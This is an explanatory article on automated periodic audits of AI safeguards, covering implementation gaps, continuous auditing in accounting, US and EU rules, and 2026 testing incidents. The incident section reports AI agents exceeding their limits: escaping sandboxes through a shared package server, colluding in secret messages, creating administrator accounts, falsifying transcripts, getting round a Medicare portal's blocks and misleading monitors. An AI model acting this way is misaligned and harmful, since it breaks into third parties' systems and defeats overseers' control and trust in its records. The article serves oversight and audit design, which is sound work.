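# Automated periodic risk audits as a requirement in AI safety frameworks

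## What an automated periodic audit is and what gaps it looks for

In AI safety, an automated periodic audit is a recurring check, done mostly by software, of whether the safeguards a developer has described for its AI model exist and work. The software compares the developer's written claims with evidence from the live system at set intervals and after specified events, such as a new release, and records each result. Interest in these audits comes from the fact that developers of the most capable models publish long documents about their safeguards, but engineers keep adjusting the underlying filters, permissions, settings and procedures after publication. An accurate document can therefore become wrong within a month, with no outward sign of the change.

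### The documents and the safeguards

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it assesses severe risks from its models and which safeguards it applies at each level of risk. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. One level of that policy, ASL-3, requires safeguards that make a model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question", according to Anthropic's May 2025 report on the protections for its model Claude Opus 4. A model report describes the tests the developer ran on a single model, the risks it found and the safeguards it put in place. Many developers call the public version a system card.

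A mitigation is a measure that lowers a risk. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Misuse filters are separate programs, often AI models called classifiers, that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Other mitigations restrict who may use a capability, confine tests to an isolated environment, or protect the model's weights (its learned numbers). A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters. In a fuller account of its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic lists real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty (payment to outsiders who find flaws), threat intelligence and rapid response to new attacks.

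A developer might write in its model report that a filter for dangerous biology requests covers all traffic to its model. A model can have several surfaces, or routes by which requests reach it, such as the chat product, the programming interface (API) that other companies' software calls, a cloud partner's service, and the developer's internal tools. Each surface may have its own software, so engineers may have to connect the filter several times, and the claim is false if they miss one.

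The claim also has to hold throughout the model's life, from training to retirement. Training produces many intermediate versions. Staff then use the model internally, often before any outsider can. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists internal misuse, theft and harmful autonomous actions among the risks before release, and says that outside reviews largely miss them. Release gives the public access, and updates bring retrained versions, new tools and new settings. Retirement ends public access, but the weights still exist and need protection. A developer may also be running preview builds for partners and variants for particular customers at the same time, so a claim that is true of the main product may be false of these other versions.

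### Evaluation, monitoring, compliance review and audit

Evaluating a model's capabilities means measuring what it can do, such as how much useful help it gives with dangerous biology when no filter blocks its answers. Monitoring means watching real use, as when staff follow up alerts about a customer who keeps asking about pathogens. A compliance review checks whether people followed a policy. An adherence assessment is a compliance review of whether a developer followed its own safety framework, for example whether it ran the required tests before a release and whether the right committee approved the result.

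An audit tests a specific claim against evidence. To audit the biology filter, a program sends test requests through every surface, checks whether the filter stops them, and compares the live settings with those in the model report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses similar definitions. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and the organisations that run them, and verification confirms whether a particular claim or commitment is true. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines evidence and gives assurance that stated information is accurate or that an organisation meets a standard.

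A developer can do its other safety work well and still have a false statement in its model report. An excellent capability evaluation doesn't show which surfaces have a filter. Monitoring that relies on the filter's alerts has a worse blind spot, because a surface without the filter produces no alerts and so appears safe. Compliance reviews can check only the paperwork. Gomez and colleagues distinguish a control's design, which an auditor can assess from policies and procedures, from its operating effectiveness, which only logs, interviews, incident records and tests can show. They cite the 2017 breach at Equifax, the credit-reporting company, which had risk registers and incident-handling policies on file but left known vulnerabilities unpatched until attackers used them.

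### Five kinds of implementation gap

An implementation gap is a difference between the mitigations a document describes and those that exist and work. The biology filter can illustrate each kind of gap.

| Gap | Example | What software can find |
|---|---|---|
| Never built | Engineers planned the filter, the model report describes it, and nobody put it into service. | Easy: the live system contains no such component, and test requests pass through. |
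| Built on only some surfaces | The filter runs in the chat product and the API but not on a cloud partner's service. | Easy, given a complete list of surfaces. |
| Weakened over time | An engineer relaxes the blocking threshold to reduce false alarms and never restores it. | Easy, given a record of the original setting. |
| Running but ineffective | The filter reads every request, but a simple rewording gets past it. | Partial: software can replay known attacks, while new ones call for human skill. |
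| Changed without an update to the document | The developer swaps in a different classifier and leaves the old description in place. | Easy to detect; a person must decide whether the change matters. |

Software works best when it can compare one record with another, or a test result with a fixed expectation. A program can read a threshold from the live configuration every hour and compare it with the documented value. It can also send a harmless phrase that engineers have set the filter to treat as dangerous, and check whether the filter blocks it. Such comparisons are well suited to detecting what Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift, in which the model stays the same while staff relax a filter, enable a tool, swap a classifier or change the rules that route some users to a different model. They warn that such modest changes can materially alter the scope for misuse.

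Making sure the list of surfaces is complete is harder, as a case at Anthropic shows. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had that access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Whether this was an implementation gap in the strict sense depends on what Anthropic had promised in its documents for that traffic. A daily test request would expose this kind of engineering failure within a day, provided that someone had put the feedback platforms on the list. Tests of only the customer-facing surfaces would have kept passing for those eleven months.

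Checking whether a filter is effective takes even more judgement, starting with what the filter is meant to stop. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the company's measures target universal jailbreaks, which are phrasings that defeat a safeguard across many dangerous requests. They do not aim to stop every jailbreak or to block single, commonly available facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. A test set full of textbook questions would therefore report failures where the filter was working as intended. A filter can also pass a test set of last year's attacks and still miss newer ones. A dangerous project split into innocent-looking requests across several chats is even harder to catch, because each request may deserve an answer on its own.

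People also have to decide what counts as a material change, meaning one large enough to cast doubt on an earlier audit conclusion. Correcting a typo in a filter's instructions is not material, and adding a new classifier almost certainly is, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no consensus on the many cases in between. Company policies also change, so an auditor has to know which version of a commitment was in force on the day of the test. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy to exclude a wider class of insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard, and recorded the amendment in a dated changelog.

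Developers can settle many of these questions in advance by keeping a control register, a list that states each documented mitigation as a testable claim, with its test, threshold, interval and owner. For example, "The filter covers all traffic" becomes one entry for each surface, and a program can mark each entry as pass or fail. People write the register, and in doing so they find sentences in the model report that are too vague to test.

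### When the checks run and who runs them

A periodic check runs on a fixed schedule, even if nothing seems to have happened. An event-triggered check runs when a specified event occurs, such as a new release, a serious incident or training compute reaching a set amount. A continuous check runs all or almost all the time. The methods compensate for each other's weaknesses. An event-triggered check works only if somebody registers a change as an event. An engineer who quietly relaxes a threshold may not register it, but a periodic check catches the change later. If a fault is equally likely to begin at any time, a yearly check finds it after six months on average, and a daily check after half a day.

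Gomez and colleagues report that the professional norm in other industries is to audit high-risk areas every year and low-risk areas every two or three years. They regard a yearly cycle as adequate for governance structures and stable technical controls, but too slow for controls that change along with the models. Quarterly audits by people would be more current, but they would mean more interviews, document requests and follow-up for the same safety and engineering teams. Automation reduces that burden because software can collect logs and settings without asking anyone for them. However, a broken test that returns a pass every night is worse than no test, so someone has to check that the audit software works. Gomez and colleagues call this a potential infinite regress, because the audit software is also a control.

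The team that operates a safeguard can run checks fastest and knows the system best, but it is assessing its own work. An internal audit team is separate from the product teams, reports to the board, and can review sensitive material without moving it outside the company. Gomez and colleagues warn that this separation weakens when auditors come from the safety teams and examine controls they recently helped to design. They favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for third parties because, they argue, an internal function alone is too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance.

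Outsiders may see too little. According to Gomez and colleagues, when METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it worked mainly from the company's answers to a list of assumptions and did not directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence. Automation eases this conflict by allowing the work to be divided. The operating team can host the test software, while an internal or outside auditor chooses the tests, keeps them secret until they run, and receives the unedited results.

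### The origin in accounting

Accountants worked on this problem decades earlier. Financial auditors traditionally examined a sample of a company's past transactions and drew conclusions about the rest. But if 1 per cent of invoices are wrong, an auditor who draws 60 at random has only about a 45 per cent chance of seeing a wrong one. A fault that begins just after a yearly audit can also continue until the next. By the 1980s large companies processed transactions in online systems that left little paper to inspect, and errors in those systems could spread through thousands of accounts before an auditor arrived.

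*Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (Groomer and Murthy, 2018, a reprint of their 1989 paper) describes how to place the auditor's code inside the accounting software. This code, called embedded audit modules, captures information of interest to an auditor as the program runs. The paper demonstrates the method on a relational database. The auditor can use the captured data to test whether the controls operate (compliance testing) and whether the figures are right (substantive testing).

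Vasarhelyi and Halper (2018), in *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems*, a reprint of a paper from 1991, described a system that watched from outside. AT&T Bell Laboratories had developed it, under the name Continuous Process Auditing System or CPAS, for the company's internal auditors. Vasarhelyi (1996), in *CPAS/CCM experiences*, later explained its workings with the example of telephone billing. Copies of the billing system's regular reports went over a network to a separate workstation. Software there extracted figures such as the number of bills due, the number held back by severe data errors and the total amount billed, compared each figure with a standard, and raised an alarm when a figure broke it. The software also tested relations between figures, for example:

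dollars billed = invoices received − value of failed edits ± change in retained invoices

Failed edits are entries that the system's own error checks reject. When a mismatch exceeded the expected variation, the auditor knew that something had gone wrong between one step and the next. Tests that auditors normally perform once a year ran every day, and the auditor stepped in only when an exception arose.

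An equation much like the billing one applies to the biology filter. On each surface, the number of requests the filter has read should equal the number the model answers plus the number the filter blocks. If the filter has read fewer, some requests are bypassing it, and an auditor can see this without opening a conversation. A similar equation can't check the filter's effectiveness, because nobody has an independent count of the dangerous requests it read and let through.

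Accounting offers more designs for automated audits than evidence that they work. Vasarhelyi tested the CPAS prototype on two very large financial systems and reported higher start-up costs than for a traditional audit. He also thought that most organisations lacked the data and experience to set good alarm thresholds. The finance magazine *CFO* reported that the company tested CPAS for four years and never implemented it. Almost three decades after the first papers, Chan, Chiu and Vasarhelyi, who advocate the method, conceded in *Continuous Auditing* (2018) that its adoption in practice was nominal and that no one had yet studied empirically whether it improves audit quality. They also noted that auditors using the method assume the controls are working when the system raises no exception.

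### Whether any code or law requires it

No known code or law in force by December 2026 requires automated periodic audits of mitigations by name. Existing rules focus on publication, incident reports and human reviews. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while giving government bodies the means to verify their claims. In September 2026 California added two laws that govern who may conduct AI audits but do not require developers to obtain one, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains.

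New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois has gone further, with annual independent compliance audits from 2028 (Tam, *United States*). Tam's survey also covers several bills in Congress with audit provisions, none of which is law yet. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for assurance but, as Gomez and colleagues read it, lets them decide how to structure that assurance. On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for further legislation, including ongoing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

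## The 2026 testing incidents: isolation that did not hold

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing. A third case, in which an OpenAI model entered an Australian government website, became public in September. The models were running as agents, carrying out many steps, such as running programs and opening web pages, without a person directing each one. Developers test an agent's hacking ability with the misuse filters off, because the filters would hide what the model can do. Safety then depends largely on the sandbox, a computing environment that separates the agent from the internet and other systems.

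A sandbox can fail because a safeguard is absent, as when a network connection that everyone believes is closed is actually open. It can also fail because an agent overcomes a safeguard that is in place, as when it finds a flaw that lets it through a closed connection. An audit that compares the sandbox's settings with its documentation will catch the first kind of failure but may miss the second, because the settings can match the documentation exactly even when an agent has overcome the safeguard.

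### Hugging Face: closed sandboxes and a shared server

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards.

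OpenAI's design gave each agent its own sandbox with no direct route to the internet. An internal server supplied the software packages the agents needed for their work. Many sandboxes used the same login for that server, and the server could fetch material from outside. Agents began leaving each other messages on it, which their ordinary permissions allowed. Later they exploited previously unknown flaws in the server's software to reach the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and the research group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

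The agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Faulty test questions contributed to the incident. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and some of those 198 may be impossible. OpenAI calculated that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198.

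OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package server. Around this time an internal team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access. | The leaders responsible for incident response remain unaware of how significant the messages are. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports network scanning, and responders trace it to an ExploitGym run. | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
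| 5 July | The server has failed under the agents' activity, and responders find that agents hold administrator control of it. | Staff take the server offline, rebuild it and block the known flaws. |
| 7 July | | Cyber tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, by a new method. | None. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. | None. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reports unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network. | Staff stop the ExploitGym runs. |

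Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement, without knowing who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff linked the attack to the agents only on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service.

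OpenAI took about nine days from the first break-in to trace it to its own models. The alert that led to the discovery came eleven and a half days after the renewed internet access on 8 July. But some of its employees had seen forbidden internet access around 26 May, 55 days before the company traced the break-in to its models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

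OpenAI has since removed the package server from this research environment. It now requires high-risk agents to run inside virtual machines with two separate layers of network isolation, and it has extended automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The company also argues for recurring checks, writing that "It is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once," because several harmless-looking changes, made over days or weeks, can together open a security gap. (An invariant is a condition that must always hold, such as "no sandbox can reach the internet".) OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to attack its research environments regularly, along with automated probes that test whether the controls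 work.

### Anthropic: a connection that everyone believed closed

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. These runs affected three real organisations in total. The test instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The connection was in fact open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the test environments, so the models didn't have to break out of the environments to reach the internet.

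In four runs Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic identified the three incidents on 24 July and sent notices on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

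Anthropic at first dated the earliest incident to April. In August, while assembling records for a review by METR, it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that had gone undiscovered for about seven months. This one involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had missed it because its first search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts (records of a model's reasoning and actions), and the agent overlooked a set of them. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer review, and found no further cases of similar severity.

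In a letter of 2 September, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He asked whether anyone had collected the network logs of these tests and who was responsible for reading them. Anthropic began its search only after a competitor's disclosure, which supports his complaint. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. The company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

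A random sample of 1 per cent of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six harmful ones. Testing the connection itself avoids this problem, because an open connection is detectable in every run that has one, even if the model never uses it.

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Before each evaluation, testers should verify that the sandbox has no internet access, unless the test needs it. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that the tasks are solvable, and run a live monitor that ends the exercise if the model leaves its permitted scope. For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an action when a model probes the sandbox aggressively or unexpectedly obtains internet access. A scan of its recent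 internal tests found several more misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

### Medicare: an agent with permission to use the web

On 18 June (19 June in eastern Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine in an internal test tried to use a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The portal blocked some of its requests, and the agent found a way around the blocks, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese explained in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent reached non-public files, including aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, and the government judged the effect minor.

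The agent needed web access for its task, so the open connection was not a fault in this case. Only the agent's training and the portal's access controls were in place to keep it out of the non-public files. The agent also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have.

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed at the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, gives the timeline. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, in a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI did not notify Services Australia, which runs the portal, until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, and the agency took the portal offline on 15 September. OpenAI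 attributed its four-week delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The review covered about 50 petabytes of data, used about 7,000 specialised processors and cost more than US$500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that the review went back to tests from November 2025.

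Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now notifies affected organisations before it fully understands an incident. It also monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended internet use. He said this monitoring allowed OpenAI to alert the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The Medicare notice had taken 12 weeks. The faster notice is encouraging, but one case is not enough to tell how many incidents the alarm misses.

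### What a recurring check would have found

The published timelines make it possible to estimate what different checks would have returned if software had run them at least daily.

| Recurring check | Hugging Face | Anthropic | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to reach an outside address directly from the sandbox | Pass, because direct access was closed | Fail by January, before the first known incident | No use, because the task needed the web |
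| Try to pass a message between two sandboxes through shared services | Fail by 12 May, when agents began doing so | No bearing, because each model worked alone | No bearing |
| Compare the server's administrator accounts with an approved list | Fail on 26 June | No bearing | No bearing |
| Compare outgoing traffic with the permitted destinations | Fail on 26 May and again on 8 July | Fail in the first run that used the connection | Pass, if the rules allowed public websites |
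| Compare the agent's actions with the limits of its task | Probable fail, weeks before the attack | Probable fail, though one type of monitor missed a case | Possible fail on 18 June |

Anthropic's case is the best argument for automated audits. A program can try to open an outside web page in seconds and block the test if the page loads. Running this check before each evaluation would have revealed the problem in minutes instead of seven months, and would probably have prevented the attacks. But someone would first have had to put Irregular's environments on the list of systems to check, as with Anthropic's feedback platforms. The false claim was also a line in a test prompt, so a control register based only on the published model report might have omitted it.

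The same check would have been falsely reassuring at OpenAI, because the sandboxes had no direct internet access, just as the design stated. Even a check that covered the indirect route could have passed if run at the wrong time. On 6 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the package server, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. An audit that afternoon could have recorded the repair as effective, yet about 35 hours later agents were on the internet again. OpenAI's plan to have its own models attack its environments continuously is better suited to finding new routes of this kind, although a failed attack shows only that one attacker found nothing in the time it had.

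Yet part of the Hugging Face case was a missing safeguard. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but nothing on the shared server enforced this. A simple test could have shown the problem about two months before the attack if someone had written down "agents cannot communicate" as a claim to test.

Checks can also reveal traces that agents leave after overcoming a safeguard. On 26 June agents created two administrator accounts on the package server, and responders found evidence of the compromise nine days later. An hourly comparison with a list of approved accounts would have exposed the new accounts on the evening they were created. By 20 July responders had another 22 such accounts to remove. This check has limits too, because agents in a later test could generate new administrator credentials whenever they needed them. The same day's activity gave agents access to some credentials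 for OpenAI's monitoring tool. Audit software therefore needs to run outside the environment it examines, with credentials that nothing inside can reach.

Earlier detection would not necessarily have stopped the attack. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, but Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. The page also could have stopped the attack only if the team had acted on it. On 27 June, responders correctly traced an alert to agents that were misusing the package server, but the run continued. Anthropic describes a similar weakness in its training environments, where human reviewers dismissed some automated warnings as false positives and left flawed environments in use. To address this problem, an audit requirement would have to cover the response as well as detection,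 including which failures halt a test and who has the authority to restart it.

In the Medicare incident, a check of settings would have found nothing wrong, because visiting a public statistics site was part of the agent's job. The problem was that the agent carried on after a refusal. Only a review of its actions could show that, and such a review depends on records that an agent may be able to influence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the Hugging Face transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may concern different records.

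A transcript can mislead a monitor even when nobody has altered it. Anthropic tested its new monitors on its own incidents and found that monitors that block actions live reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. A network log kept outside the sandbox would have shown connections to real addresses.

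## The European Union's Code of Practice: yearly adherence checks and automated evaluations

The European Commission published its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it well before the 2026 incidents. The Code comes close to requiring automated periodic audits. It combines quick tests throughout a model's life, reports every six months and a yearly review of whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. But the quick tests measure how dangerous a model is, and a developer can complete the yearly review without testing any safeguards.

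### Legal standing

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are meant to be the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Act is vague about how developers should do this. The Code's Safety and Security chapter supplies the detail. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

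Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the other signatories. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

The Code's first objective states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. CSET, by contrast, says that signing brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code also complies with the Act. Article 55 of the Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, could therefore find a signatory with complete paperwork in breach because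 its safeguards don't work.

The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced models.

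### The timetable

The chapter's main deadlines are as follows:

| When | What the signatory must do | Where in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout the model's life | Run lighter-touch evaluations at trigger points of its own choosing | Measures 1.1 and 1.2 |
| At least two weeks before release | Approve its safety framework, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days | Measures 1.1 and 1.4 |
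| By release | Complete a full risk assessment and give the AI Office the model report | Measures 1.2 and 7.7 |
| Before releasing a change that materially undermines the safety justification | Repeat the full assessment and update the model report | Measure 7.6 |
| Every six months | Update the model report for its most capable models, with exceptions | Measure 7.6 |
| Every six months | Check which people and programs have access to unreleased weights | Appendix 4.3 |
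| Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason for doubt | Assess whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it | Measure 1.3 |
| Two to 15 days after learning of the model's part in a serious incident | Send the AI Office a first report | Measure 9.3 |

Measure 1.2 requires signatories to assess risk continuously. Between full assessments, they run "lighter-touch model evaluations", and the Code gives automated evaluations as an example. A developer might test a model on a fixed set of biology questions each time its training compute doubles, and begin a full assessment if the score jumps. The Code suggests basing the trigger points for these evaluations on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power a model uses to answer, or affordances, such as the tools it can use. The signatory chooses among these, and Measure 1.1 requires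 it to describe and justify its choice in its framework.

Checks have to start early because, under Commission guidelines quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training. Later versions that the developer builds from that run count as the same model. The developer can stop monitoring use when it withdraws the model from the market, but it must protect the weights until it securely deletes them or makes them public.

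The yearly framework assessment covers both adequacy and adherence. For the biology filter, that would mean assessing whether a filter of that kind is enough for the risk and whether the company ran it as promised in its framework. The company must record each instance of non-adherence since the previous assessment, with the reasons, and draw up a plan if it sees a risk of further lapses.

Measure 1.3 also requires an earlier assessment if the signatory has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its framework or its adherence to it. Examples in the text include a mitigation that has become materially less effective and a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, possibly one from another company. News such as OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face attack can therefore give another developer reason to reassess its whole framework.

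Updating a model report is a larger job than a yearly adherence review, because the signatory must base the update on a full risk assessment. The six-month rule has three exceptions. A signatory need not send an update if:

- the model's capabilities, propensities (its tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive) and affordances have not changed since the last report;
- it will release a more capable model in less than a month; or
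- the model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model that the developer has already assessed, for every risk it has identified.

The exception for an unchanged model doesn't mention safeguards. If an engineer relaxes the biology filter, the model's capabilities stay the same. The AI Office could argue that the affordances have changed, because the Code groups affordances with other sources of risk, including how easily attackers can remove a model's guardrails. On a narrower reading, the developer could skip the update. Another clause of Measure 7.6 requires an update whenever the developer has reasonable grounds to believe its safety justification no longer holds, but a developer that never tests the filter may have no such grounds.

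The exception for an imminent release can also leave a model without updates. Customers may keep using the older model for months, but the six-month rule stops covering it once it is no longer among the developer's most capable models.

### Evidence that an audit could use

Although the European Commission's Code does not require an automated audit of safeguards, it makes signatories produce much of the material for one:

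| Where in the Code | What the signatory must produce | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 7.1 | A description of the model versions on the market or in use, and how their mitigations differ | A first list of surfaces to test |
| Measure 7.2 | The foreseeable conditions under which its safety justification would fail | Conditions for software to watch |
| Measure 7.3 | A description of all mitigations, how they withstand attack, and the limits of the safety mitigations | Entries for a control register |
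| Measure 3.5 | Information from monitoring after release, for example from user reports and bug bounties | Signs that a filter is failing in practice |
| Measure 8.1 | A clear assignment of who gives the board assurance about risk management | Someone outside the product teams to receive the results |
| Measure 10.1 | Detailed records of the safety mitigations, the connections between software components, and key decisions | Documents to compare with the live system |
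| Appendix 4.5 | Frequent attack exercises, and regular outside security reviews where in-house expertise is inadequate | Evidence on the protection of the weights |

The conditions in Measure 7.2 may be the most useful item. Suppose a developer justifies a release on the grounds that its biology filter reads all traffic and blocks 95 of 100 known attacks. The justification fails if some traffic bypasses the filter or the block rate falls below 95 per cent, and software can check both every night. However, the Code does not require measurable conditions, so a developer could probably satisfy Measure 7.2 by writing that the justification would fail "if the filter became materially less effective", which no program can test without a threshold.

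Measure 7.1 could reveal that a safeguard runs in only some of the places where a model is offered. The Code's glossary treats the same model with different mitigations as different versions. If a filter runs in the chat product but not on a cloud partner's service, the developer arguably has two versions and must describe the difference, but it can do so only if it knows about the difference. Measure 10.1's duty to explain how the model fits into larger systems is also limited to what the developer knows, since it applies only "insofar as the Signatory is aware".

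Outside testers can supply evidence the developer lacks. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. An evaluator can measure how much the safeguards contribute by sending the same dangerous requests to both versions. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the signatory can choose how to provide access, for example through its API, and a good result through the API is little evidence of how safe the model is on a partner's cloud.

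The provisions on assurance are looser. A company can satisfy Measure 8.1 by having its head of internal audit, or someone similar, report to the board on whether its risk management is adequate, with outside assurance "as appropriate". The outside reviews in Appendix 4.5 concern security, such as protection against hackers and dishonest employees, so a reviewer could confirm that the weights are safe from theft without examining the biology filter.

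Measure 10.1 requires the company to keep its records of safety mitigations up to date and retain them for at least ten years after release. Records of decisions and processes may stay in different parts of the company until the AI Office asks for them. Someone would have to turn the relevant records into a control register before an automated audit could use them.

### No duty to prove that safeguards are running

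The automated evaluations in Measure 1.2 assess the risks from the model. They would show, for example, that a new version gives better help with dangerous biology, but they need not show whether a filter keeps that help from users. They are also exempt from the Code's quality rules for evaluations in Appendix 3. Those rules require valid and reproducible results, methods that bring out the model's full abilities, and suitably qualified teams with enough time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations.

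The exemption makes sense for quick tests, since a nightly check can't take 20 business days, but it also exempts them from the passage that comes closest to an audit of safeguards. Appendix 3.3 requires evaluations to take into account how far mitigations "work as planned", whether anyone has circumvented or deactivated them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. Signatories must do this during a full risk assessment, which they carry out before release and when they update the model report. A recital states that it is important to assess mitigations continuously, but the Code sets no test for doing so between full assessments.

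No measure requires proof that a mitigation described in the model report is running everywhere the model is deployed. Measure 5.1 requires the developer to put appropriate mitigations in place, and Measure 7.3 requires it to describe them. Appendix 3.3 comes closest, but it lets the developer decide how widely and deeply to test, depending on how much its safety case relies on the mitigation. Under a lenient reading, testing the filter only in the chat product might be enough.

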